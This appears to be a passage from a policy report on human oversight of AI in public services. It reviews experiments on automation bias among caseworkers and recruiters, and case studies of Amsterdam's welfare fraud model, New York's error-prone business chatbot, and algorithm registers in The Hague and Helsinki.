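For an experiment in *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. Their work is similar to a city's benefits work. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance in California, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question, and the researchers had fixed in advance how many suggestions would be right.

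| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average. But caseworkers with an almost perfect chatbot still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, although they could have scored at least 96% by copying its answers.

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. There were 35 questions, most of them hard, on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion from the chatbot. Without advice, caseworkers got 38% of these questions right, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by about 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on the easy questions, from 75% to about 30%. Evidently, many caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own followed the chatbot's suggestion instead.

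They also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the chatbot's quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it. Years of experience were only weakly related to their scores.

The test was harder than office work because the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, but easier because, among other things, they didn't have to work out how to phrase a question to the chatbot. The participants advise applicants and don't decide their cases, and they said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. More than a third failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results, arguing that real caseworkers are distracted too, and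 the results without them were in the same direction.

Chatbots still make enough mistakes for this to matter. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI helps people with the US food-assistance programme, the best model scored about 77% in October 2026. A chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles got 85% of the experiment's multiple-choice questions right, but scored only 76% on a sample of open-ended questions.

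Nava's chatbot also had a 14-week trial in real offices, where caseworkers tended to use it less over time, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Laboratory experiments can't predict this decline because their participants see the advice whether they want it or not.

### Unemployment officials in Colorado

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with eight officials who decide unemployment claims for Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official has to send them follow-up questions. The researchers built a tool that used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to suggest topics and draft these questions. The officials handled real past claims, with the tool one week and without it the next, and produced 788 sets of questions. Six members of the agency's quality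 team and its senior management then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight officials called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers saw no clear difference in quality. Officials asked slightly more questions with the tool, an average of 4.3 compared with 3.8 without it. The two who said it often helped them find new topics wrote better drafts with it, so it may be most useful to weaker or less experienced staff.

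A before-and-after comparison would have made the tool look like a success. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred the drafts officials wrote without AI during the trial to the original questions, by 56% to 26%. The officials may have been unusually skilled, or they may have worked more carefully because they had no backlog or knew researchers were watching. A city that compares its new software with last year's files could easily credit the software with improvements that came from officials taking more care.

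This trial is small, and managers helped choose the participants. It also tested whether AI improves officials' questions, not whether officials notice a wrong recommendation. The trial is still a good reason not to treat staff satisfaction as evidence that oversight works.

### Advice that discriminates

A reviewer who can catch a wrong date in a file may still miss that a system treats one group worse than another. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that each professional chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much borrowed money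 to return. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

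Despite the warning, the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also biased choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

However, the professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the professionals' attitude as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored much of the useful advice, but the advice they did take was enough to make their choices discriminatory. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes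 in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Participants had a few euros at stake, and none took part as a public official. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which city staff might well ask for too.

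People follow biased advice much more closely in some other experiments. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports a rate of about 90%. In a University of Washington experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and details such as their names indicated their race. The participants' choices shifted with the simulated AI's bias.

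The candidates' equal qualifications help to explain why. If two candidates are equally good, nothing in either file shows that the AI's preference is wrong, and the discrimination is visible only across many decisions. A caseworker who sees one flagged applicant at a time has the same problem, however careful she is, so the city needs someone else to compare how often the software flags different groups.

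Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *Just Like I Thought* that street-level bureaucrats (officials who deal directly with the public) trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. These officials are therefore least likely to question the software when they make the same mistake it does.

In earlier Dutch experiments, participants saw predictions of how well teachers would perform, along with evidence that contradicted the predictions. They were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert, but they tended to accept either source's prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. A repeat with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, did not find this effect. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, so it is unclear how common the problem is among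 officials.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It expresses the differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems.

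People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. This loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a caseworker does when accepting or refusing a claim.

How well people and AI did together depended a lot on which was better alone. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

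The Los Angeles experiment fits this pattern, but it used newer technology, a simulated chatbot. Once the chatbot was right more than about 80% of the time, the caseworkers who used it did worse than the chatbot would have done alone.

A conscientious reviewer can add more errors than she corrects, as an example with invented numbers shows. Software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations about benefit claims, and 50 are wrong. A caseworker reviews them all and overturns 40% of the wrong ones, which corrects 20 and leaves 30. She also overturns 4% of the 950 right ones, which adds 38 new errors and raises the total from 50 to 68.

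Her 4% looks harmless beside her 40%, but it applies to 19 times as many cases. Review reduces the number of errors only if

share wrong × share of wrong ones overturned > share right × share of right ones overturned.

When 5% of recommendations are wrong, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong one as a right one, but she is only ten times as likely. The table shows several ways the same office could do better or worse, with figures rounded to whole cases.

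| Situation | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| She overturns only 1% of right recommendations | 50 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| She overturns 80% of wrong recommendations | 50 | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| The software is worse and gets 200 wrong | 200 | 80 | 32 | 152 |
| She reviews only 200 doubtful cases, which include 35 of the 50 errors | 50 | 14 | 7 | 43 |

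Doubling the number of errors she catches barely helps, because she still adds 38 of her own. Making her more careful about overruling the software works better, for instance by having her point to a fact in the file that it missed. Sending her only the doubtful cases also helps and saves most of her time. But the city then needs a reliable way to find those cases, and nobody checks the rest, which contain 15 errors.

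At her rates, the caseworker removes more errors than she adds only if the software gets more than about 9% of cases wrong. If the software is more accurate than that, her review makes the results worse. A city that buys a better model therefore can't assume that its old review procedure still works.

In a log of overrides, her 58 reversals would look like healthy independence, but 38 of those 58 recommendations were right.

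The caseworkers in Los Angeles were much further from correcting as many mistakes as they added. On the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, they answered incorrectly about 27% of the time after a right suggestion and correctly about a fifth of the time after a wrong one. At those rates, their corrections would outnumber the mistakes they added only if the chatbot were wrong more than half the time. Most of these questions were hard, though, and a caseworker with the rulebook open would probably do better.

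A city shouldn't treat all errors as equally bad, as a simple count does. If each of the 20 errors the caseworker corrects would have denied a family rent support, and each of the 38 she adds delays a payment by a day, her review is clearly worth having. It does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than 1.9 times as harmful as those she adds.

Reviewers may be worst at correcting these harsh errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the error left after the experts revised it was 22% larger if they thought an AI had given it. If caseworkers behave the same way, a severe risk score may survive review partly because it came from a computer.

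### What might make reviewers better

Explaining the software's advice has a poor record as a remedy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor a statement of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw an explanation for every recommendation and still did not stop the discrimination.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this is too pessimistic. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. People and AI together did better than the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations when participants received both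 explanations and feedback, but worse by 0.31 when they received explanations without feedback.

An explanation may make bad advice more persuasive until people learn how often the advice is wrong. But the gain of 0.30 is uncertain, since the plausible range runs from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48. Berger and colleagues also compared different experiments, none of which had tested the same task with and without results, so something else about the experiments could explain the difference.

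There is evidence against the idea too. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also mentions child welfare experts in the UK who did correct an algorithm's wrong advice. It probably matters whether reviewers have their own knowledge to check the software's advice against.

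A benefits office could still try telling caseworkers how their cases turned out on appeal and in random checks. Appeals alone would mislead them, because many people who wrongly lose a benefit never appeal, and caseworkers would count those cases as successes.

There is little evidence on training. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test intended to reveal unconscious bias. This is a modest improvement from a brief exercise, and the experiment doesn't show whether it lasts. In Los Angeles, experience was only weakly linked to accuracy, which suggests that years in the job don't replace practice with the particular software, including practice on cases where it is wrong.

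Reviewers need time to exercise meaningful human control, but these experiments provide little evidence about how much. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with the chatbot and 38 without it, so they neither used the advice to work faster nor took extra time to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking among the possible remedies for automation bias. The Colorado officials, working without a backlog, wrote better questions than the agency had sent under normal conditions. Extra time could explain the difference, but so could the officials' skill or the researchers' attention.

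It might help more to have the caseworker decide before she sees the advice. Her view is then her own, and the office can review the files where she and the software disagree. The best support for this comes from medicine. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers combined over 40,000 separate diagnoses by people and AI models, and the combinations were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone. People and machines tend to make different mistakes, so their errors partly cancel out.

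That method combines independent answers, whereas a caseworker who sees the score after making her own decision may still change her mind for a bad reason. Having her decide first also loses most of the time the software was supposed to save, because she has to read every file. A city could reserve this approach for decisions like stopping someone's rent support, or use it on a random sample of cases to find out how much the score influences her.

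Making people answer for their mistakes is the remedy closest to the toolbox's purpose, but the experiments hardly test it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants planned events with the help of AI. Although the researchers offered a bonus for the best response, participants rarely checked the AI's output, and they left out important details when the AI did. A bonus, though, is different from having to explain a refusal to an appeals body. The caseworkers in Los Angeles and the professionals in Italy and Germany didn't have to defend their choices to a superior, so their results don't show whether accountability would have made them more careful.

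A city can also divide a decision between a person and the AI, instead of asking the person to check all of it. In a benefits office, software could add up income from payslips while a caseworker judges whether a hospital stay excuses a missed deadline. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis divided the task in advance like this. Their average result was positive, at 0.22 standard deviations, but too uncertain to rely on.

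### How a city office differs from a laboratory

Researchers running an experiment know the right answer, but a decision in an office may not have one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, gives the example of hiring, where a supplier and an employer can disagree about what is fair. When people disagree about the correct outcome, it is difficult to prove that an official erred because of the software, and the paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable way to do so for now. The error calculations work for a miscounted payslip, but less well for judging whether a family's need is urgent.

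Laboratory reviewers also work for only an hour or so, while a caseworker may use the same software for years. She could learn its weaknesses, as Berger and colleagues hope, or she could stop checking its recommendations after 500 correct ones in a row. Researchers often plant many errors so that they have enough to measure. A city would hope for few errors, but staying alert is probably harder when they are rare.

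Caseworkers may catch more or fewer of an algorithm's mistakes in an office than in an experiment. A caseworker in an office can phone the applicant, consult a colleague or look up the rule, all of which should help. She may also have 60 files waiting and a manager who asks about every override but never about the recommendations she accepts. An experiment that tests everyone under the same quiet conditions can't measure how such a manager affects her decisions.

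A city can measure how many wrong recommendations its own staff overturn, and how many right ones. It could slip copies of closed cases, some with errors added on purpose, into the normal queue and count the results. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which files are tests. With a few hundred of these files, the head of benefits would have her own figures to replace the invented 40% and 4%.

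## What happened when five cities considered or used AI

Amsterdam did something close to this kind of test. Before it let software screen welfare applications, it measured how often the software and its own caseworkers wrongly flagged applicants as suspicious. It later let journalists check the results, so its project is unusually well documented.

ITU's press release mentions two other cities, Helsinki and eThekwini, the South African municipality that includes Durban. MoveTheNeedle.news adds two failures, Amsterdam's welfare software and New York's chatbot for businesses. An article by the city network Eurocities, *How European cities are making AI work for people*, covers The Hague, which turned a system down. The five cases can show who answered for a decision about AI and what made it possible to answer. They can't show whether the toolbox works, because they all began before it came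 out.

### Amsterdam: how Smart Check scored applicants

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass a suspicious one to the city's investigators. The investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced, and payments may arrive late during an investigation. In more than half of these investigations they find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

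Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' technical account of the investigation, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. At that rate, about 70 out of 1,000 people would be investigated, and more than 35 of those 70 would have done nothing wrong.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial review. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Pulitzer Center's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. City documents projected that the software would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

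Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate a person's ethnic background. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department.

The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates how much each fact contributes to a person's score and adds the contributions up. Staff can see, for example, how much a third address raised someone's score. This solved one problem that worried philosophers of responsibility, because a caseworker could explain where a score came from, although the explanation didn't establish whether the score was right.

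The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports identifies two weaknesses in that data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", so suspicious cases were far more common in the data than among ordinary applicants. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively. If they had suspected one group too readily, the model could learn to do the same.

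### Amsterdam: the first test and the attempt to fix the bias

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives the original model's error rates for people with and without Dutch nationality. Converted into people and rounded, they look like this:

| Out of every 100 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
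|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 21 | 35 |
| Wrongly flagged | 14 | 18 |
| Not flagged, and nothing amiss | 39 | 23 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 26 | 24 |

The 14 and the 18 in the table are the people wrongly flagged, meaning that the model marked them for investigation although their applications gave no good reason for one. About half of the applicants in the table were worth investigating, far more than the 7% whom caseworkers normally flagged. The figures are therefore useful for comparing the two groups, but not for estimating how many people Smart Check would wrongly flag in an ordinary week.

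Whether the model was unfair, and to whom, depends on which error rate in the table is used. Among applicants with nothing amiss, it flagged 26% of the Dutch and 44% of the others, which looks like bias against non-Dutch applicants. But its flags were less reliable for Dutch applicants, with 40% of them wrong, compared with 33% for the others.

Amsterdam chose to compare the number of wrongly flagged people per 100 applicants in each group. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should bear an equal share of that burden. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

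The city also measured its caseworkers' bias in the same way, which governments rarely do before introducing software. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to justified investigations of applicants with a Western nationality and less to those of applicants with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for unjustified investigations. Non-Western applicants with nothing amiss therefore counted for more, which weakened the link in the training data between suspicion and facts that were common among non-Western applicants.

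On the test data, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the data scientists had not tried to correct any other bias. Men remained worse off, and the model became less fair to parents, a group the city had not checked.

Fixing one kind of unfairness can also make another worse, as the table shows. Suppose the city reduced the wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants from 18 to 14 and changed nothing else. Each group would then have 14 wrongly flagged people per 100. But only 14 of the 49 flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, or 29%, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants, so the gap in reliability between the two groups' flags would widen. Lighthouse Reports points out that such trade-offs are unavoidable when the groups differ in how many of their members are worth investigating.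 Somebody has to choose which kind of unfairness matters most, and in Amsterdam officials did so before most elected councillors knew about the project.

### Amsterdam: objections and the 2023 pilot

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's members persuaded the city to use fewer facts and to leave out age, but in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". Because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, they thought it disproportionate to run every applicant through an algorithm.

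The city went ahead even though the council had asked it to stop. In *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page on Open Research Amsterdam, the city credits the council with "valuable input" but does not mention this request. Amsterdam consulted the people affected, as the toolbox reportedly recommends, and improved its model as a result, but it overruled the council on the question that mattered most to its members.

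Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a different objection. He wrote that reweighting by nationality might help migrants overall while the model still treated migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, unfairly. A city can keep testing smaller groups, but the fewer people a group has, the harder it is to tell a real bias from chance.

In the pilot, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July.

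| Who or what did the screening | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | Men and non-Dutch nationals, especially non-Western ones |
| Reweighted model, on past applications | Men and parents, with little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

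The strength of the evidence for bias against women depends on how many people that 22% is based on. If the model had wrongly flagged 98 of 800 women and 80 of 800 men, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. If it had wrongly flagged 196 of 800 women and 160 of 800 men, the chance would be about 3%.

The causes are also uncertain. MoveTheNeedle.news attributes the outcome to biased historical data. That can explain the first model's results, but it doesn't easily explain why the bias changed direction when the model was used on new applicants. Lighthouse Reports finds the drop in performance hard to explain, but suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, a smaller share of whom deserve investigation than in the training data. Raising the threshold would have reduced flags but not necessarily removed the bias.

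Privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests on its own computers and sent back totals, which the journalists had to take partly on trust. Some reruns did not exactly match the city's earlier figures, but the overall findings were the same.

The city's plan for human oversight was strong. One employee in the enforcement department checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, in another department, made the final decision. The city also wrote instructions and provided training to guard against automation bias. These steps may well have prevented wrong refusals. But investigations still increased, so the first employee evidently didn't screen out all the extra flags, and an investigation is itself harmful to an applicant with nothing to hide.

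### Amsterdam: who stopped it

The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model didn't discriminate. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm had shown enormous bias.

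This is close to Green's idea that the agency should have to prove its case. The evidence of bias may not have been conclusive, but Groot Wassink did not wait for opponents to prove that the model discriminated. The city had put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and was willing to lose that money.

Groot Wassink answered for Smart Check. He could do so because the city had chosen a measure of unfairness before the pilot and then collected the figures for each group, and because the council could question him. The council's role was weaker. Its members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for their vote. Groot Wassink addressed his explanation to politicians, and the Pulitzer Center article mentions no apology or compensation for the people whom investigators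 had needlessly troubled during the pilot.

The screening was still unfair after Amsterdam stopped the software and went back to caseworkers. By the city's own analysis, the caseworkers wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, and so far it has given a much fuller account of its algorithm than of its staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the return to the old process "a bit like no decision". An official who stops an AI system for being biased should also have to answer for whatever replaces it.

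### New York: a chatbot that gave illegal advice

Reporters found errors in New York City's chatbot by asking it questions, without needing access to files or code. The city launched the chatbot on its MyCity website in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop" for business owners. In March 2024 The Markup, a newsroom that covers technology, asked it questions with known answers. The chatbot replied that employers could take their workers' tips, that businesses could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. THE CITY (2024) reported that all three answers were wrong, apart from rare exceptions to the voucher rule.

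The correct answers were easy to find. Quartz noted that, according to the city's own website, discriminating against tenants because of a lawful source of income, including rental assistance, had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. Before the launch, an employee with fifty such questions could probably have found the problem in a day.

The Markup's questions can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot was wrong, because the reporters chose them instead of randomly sampling what business owners ask. A spokesperson for the city's technology office told Engadget (2024) that the service had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers", but did not say how many answers had been inaccurate. The spokesperson also pointed out that the site labelled the chatbot as a trial version and advised people to check its replies against the links provided.

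That disclaimer left the shop owner to check the chatbot's advice. If she followed it and kept her employees' tips, they could hold her responsible, while the city could point to its warning.

Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to MapQuest, an early website for driving directions that improved with time. The comparison is weak because a driver soon notices that a road isn't there, while an employer may not learn that an answer was wrong until an inspector or a lawyer arrives. In NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" and criticised it for releasing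 unproven software without oversight.

In January 2026, almost two years after its tests, The Markup reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut the chatbot down. In August, the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city governs AI more generally. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reported DiNapoli's finding that New York had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023.

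In October the Mamdani administration proposed strict rules for businesses' customer service chatbots. Sundaram (2026) wrote in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that companies would have to tell customers when they use an automated system and let them talk to a person instead. The systems would also have to help people in a reasonable time and avoid giving irrelevant or incorrect information. A chatbot like MyCity's would fail this standard if the city applied it to its own services.

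Adams and his technology office answered for the chatbot by explaining themselves in public. They did so because any reporter could type in a question and compare the reply with the law. But their accountability went no further than explaining. Business owners got no promise that the city would stand by the chatbot's advice, and a mayor who had not launched the service decided to end it.

### The Hague: a system the city turned down

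The Eurocities article reports in one sentence that The Hague refused to use AI to classify job applicants because of the risk of bias. It does not state who made the decision, whether the city had tested a product, or how it selects applicants instead.

The Hague's concern about bias was reasonable. Participants in the hiring experiments tended to follow biased recommendations, so a recruiter would probably have been a poor safeguard. But human recruiters have biases too, so refusing to use AI avoided a new source of discrimination without necessarily reducing the existing one. To find out how biased its recruiters are, the city would have to measure bias in their decisions, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers.

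A city that turns down one system may be less cautious about another. Algorithm Register's *Application for benefits Assistance /Bbz Maintenance* describes an algorithm that The Hague uses to check whether people are eligible for benefits, based on what they enter in the application form. The city classed it as "impactful" and marked it as in use, but left the field for an impact assessment empty. The city may still have done an assessment, and an algorithm that checks a form against fixed rules is easier to explain than one that predicts behaviour. But residents can't learn from the entry why The Hague accepted this system and refused the other.

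Michael Stam, a policy adviser to The Hague, attributes the city's choices to an AI strategy meant to keep its work correct, ethical and within policy. He does not claim to have made the decision, and the article does not name anyone who did. The Hague is the only one of the five cities that clearly followed the toolbox's rule on refusing AI, but it is also the one where it is hardest to say who was answerable. A short, signed refusal giving the reasons would have been enough to make that clear.

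### Helsinki: a public list and a duty to tell people

Helsinki publishes an algorithm register, which lists the AI systems the city uses, the purpose of each, and the people responsible for supervising it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, current entries include a chatbot for parking and streets, another for rental housing, and a virtual assistant for the library. None of the three decides whether someone receives money or a home, so they can't show whether a register would help a person with a complaint about a benefit decision.

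On 27 October 2026 the city added guidance on telling people when it uses AI. Its services must disclose AI use whenever it affects the service a customer receives, how the city processes the customer's case, or content the city publishes. In digital services, the notice must appear on the screen people are using.

The second of these conditions is the most valuable for residents. As described, it would require notice even when the applicant never deals with a machine, such as when an official reads a risk score before making a decision. A register alone can't alert people this way, because they have to suspect that AI was involved before they look it up. The notice reaches them while they can still ask about it.

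The guidance also requires staff to verify information before the city publishes it. That is practical for a web page but not for a chatbot's replies, so the city still depends on testing and complaints to find errors in them.

Of the five cities, Helsinki handles responsibility best because it identifies who is responsible before anything goes wrong. A tenant with a complaint about the housing chatbot can look up who supervises it. MoveTheNeedle.news describes no case of someone doing this and getting a mistake corrected, so the arrangement is promising but unproven.

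### Are algorithm registers complete, and does anyone use them?

In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argued that the AI registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki covered only a limited number of systems. They warned of "ethics theater", in which a list of harmless tools makes government AI look normal and well controlled while attention moves away from its use in welfare. Their paper is a commentary, and they did not count the missing entries.

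The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2024 that only 5% of the AI systems it had identified in national bodies were in the public register. Cities may do better or worse, but the figure is a good reason not to treat a system's absence from a register as evidence that the government doesn't use it.

Even a listed system may have an incomplete entry. Amsterdam's page in the Algorithm Register lists software that compares faces when people register with the city, to detect someone using a lookalike's identity document. Like the entry for The Hague's benefits algorithm, this one has the status "in use", the label "impactful" and an empty field for the impact assessment.

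A detailed entry can also mislead. The city last updated Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register in September 2025, almost two years after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot. The entry marks the system as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at finding suspicious applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. Both claims date from before the pilot, and the entry leaves out the pilot's results, so a resident who read only this page would reasonably wonder why the city stopped using the system.

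Someone who wants more information than a register entry contains usually has to ask for it. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) used freedom-of-information requests to ask ten municipalities for every impact assessment and bias analysis of their algorithms. One of its concerns was outdated data. If a person once had too much money to qualify for welfare but no longer does, and the municipality has not updated its records, the algorithm may wrongly treat the person as ineligible. A register entry that lists "information about assets" does not show whether the information is current.

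There is much less evidence on whether residents use registers. *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini, 2026) compared 27 registers, reports and other transparency initiatives by their methods, scope and structure, rather than by whether residents used them. A city could measure use fairly cheaply by counting visits to each entry, questions to the contact address, and complaints that mention the register.

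A register could be useful even if few people read it, because one journalist or lawyer who reads an entry may help thousands of others. In Amsterdam, however, the journalists learned what went wrong from the code, documents and test results that the city gave them. For a system that affects people's income, the register should link to such material and report the outcome of any trial.

### eThekwini: a map of 1.5 million buildings

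The UN's other example poses much less risk to individuals. eThekwini uses the Building and Establishment Automated Mapper (BEAM), software that detects rooftops in aerial and satellite images. The United Nations Innovation Technology Accelerator for Cities (UNITAC) developed BEAM with municipal partners to give planners better data on the city's buildings.

According to UNITAC figures reported by MoveTheNeedle.news, BEAM mapped more than 1.5 million building footprints, or outlines on the ground, in about 72 hours, a job that previously took months. For planners deciding where to build housing and water pipes, a map they can redo in three days is better than one that is out of date before it is finished.

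But these figures come from the organisation that built the software, with no independent check. They measure speed and volume, not how many roofs BEAM missed or marked where there were none. An error rate of only 1% would mean 15,000 mistakes. The mistakes probably wouldn't be spread evenly, because a detached house is easy to outline from the air, while small homes that stand wall to wall in an informal settlement can look like a single roof. A planner who used the count to allocate water taps would then give too few to the people who need them most.

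An independent check would be quite simple. Surveyors could pick random blocks in formal suburbs and informal settlements, count the buildings on foot, and compare the results with the map. They would report missed and false buildings separately for each type of area, since a good average could hide a poor result in the settlements.

People can check BEAM this way because a building is either there or not. Smart Check had no such ground truth, so experts used their own judgment to decide whether it had been right. This difference is a large part of why mapping is a safer use of AI than screening people. Mapping is also safer because detecting a roof doesn't lead to anyone being sent a letter.

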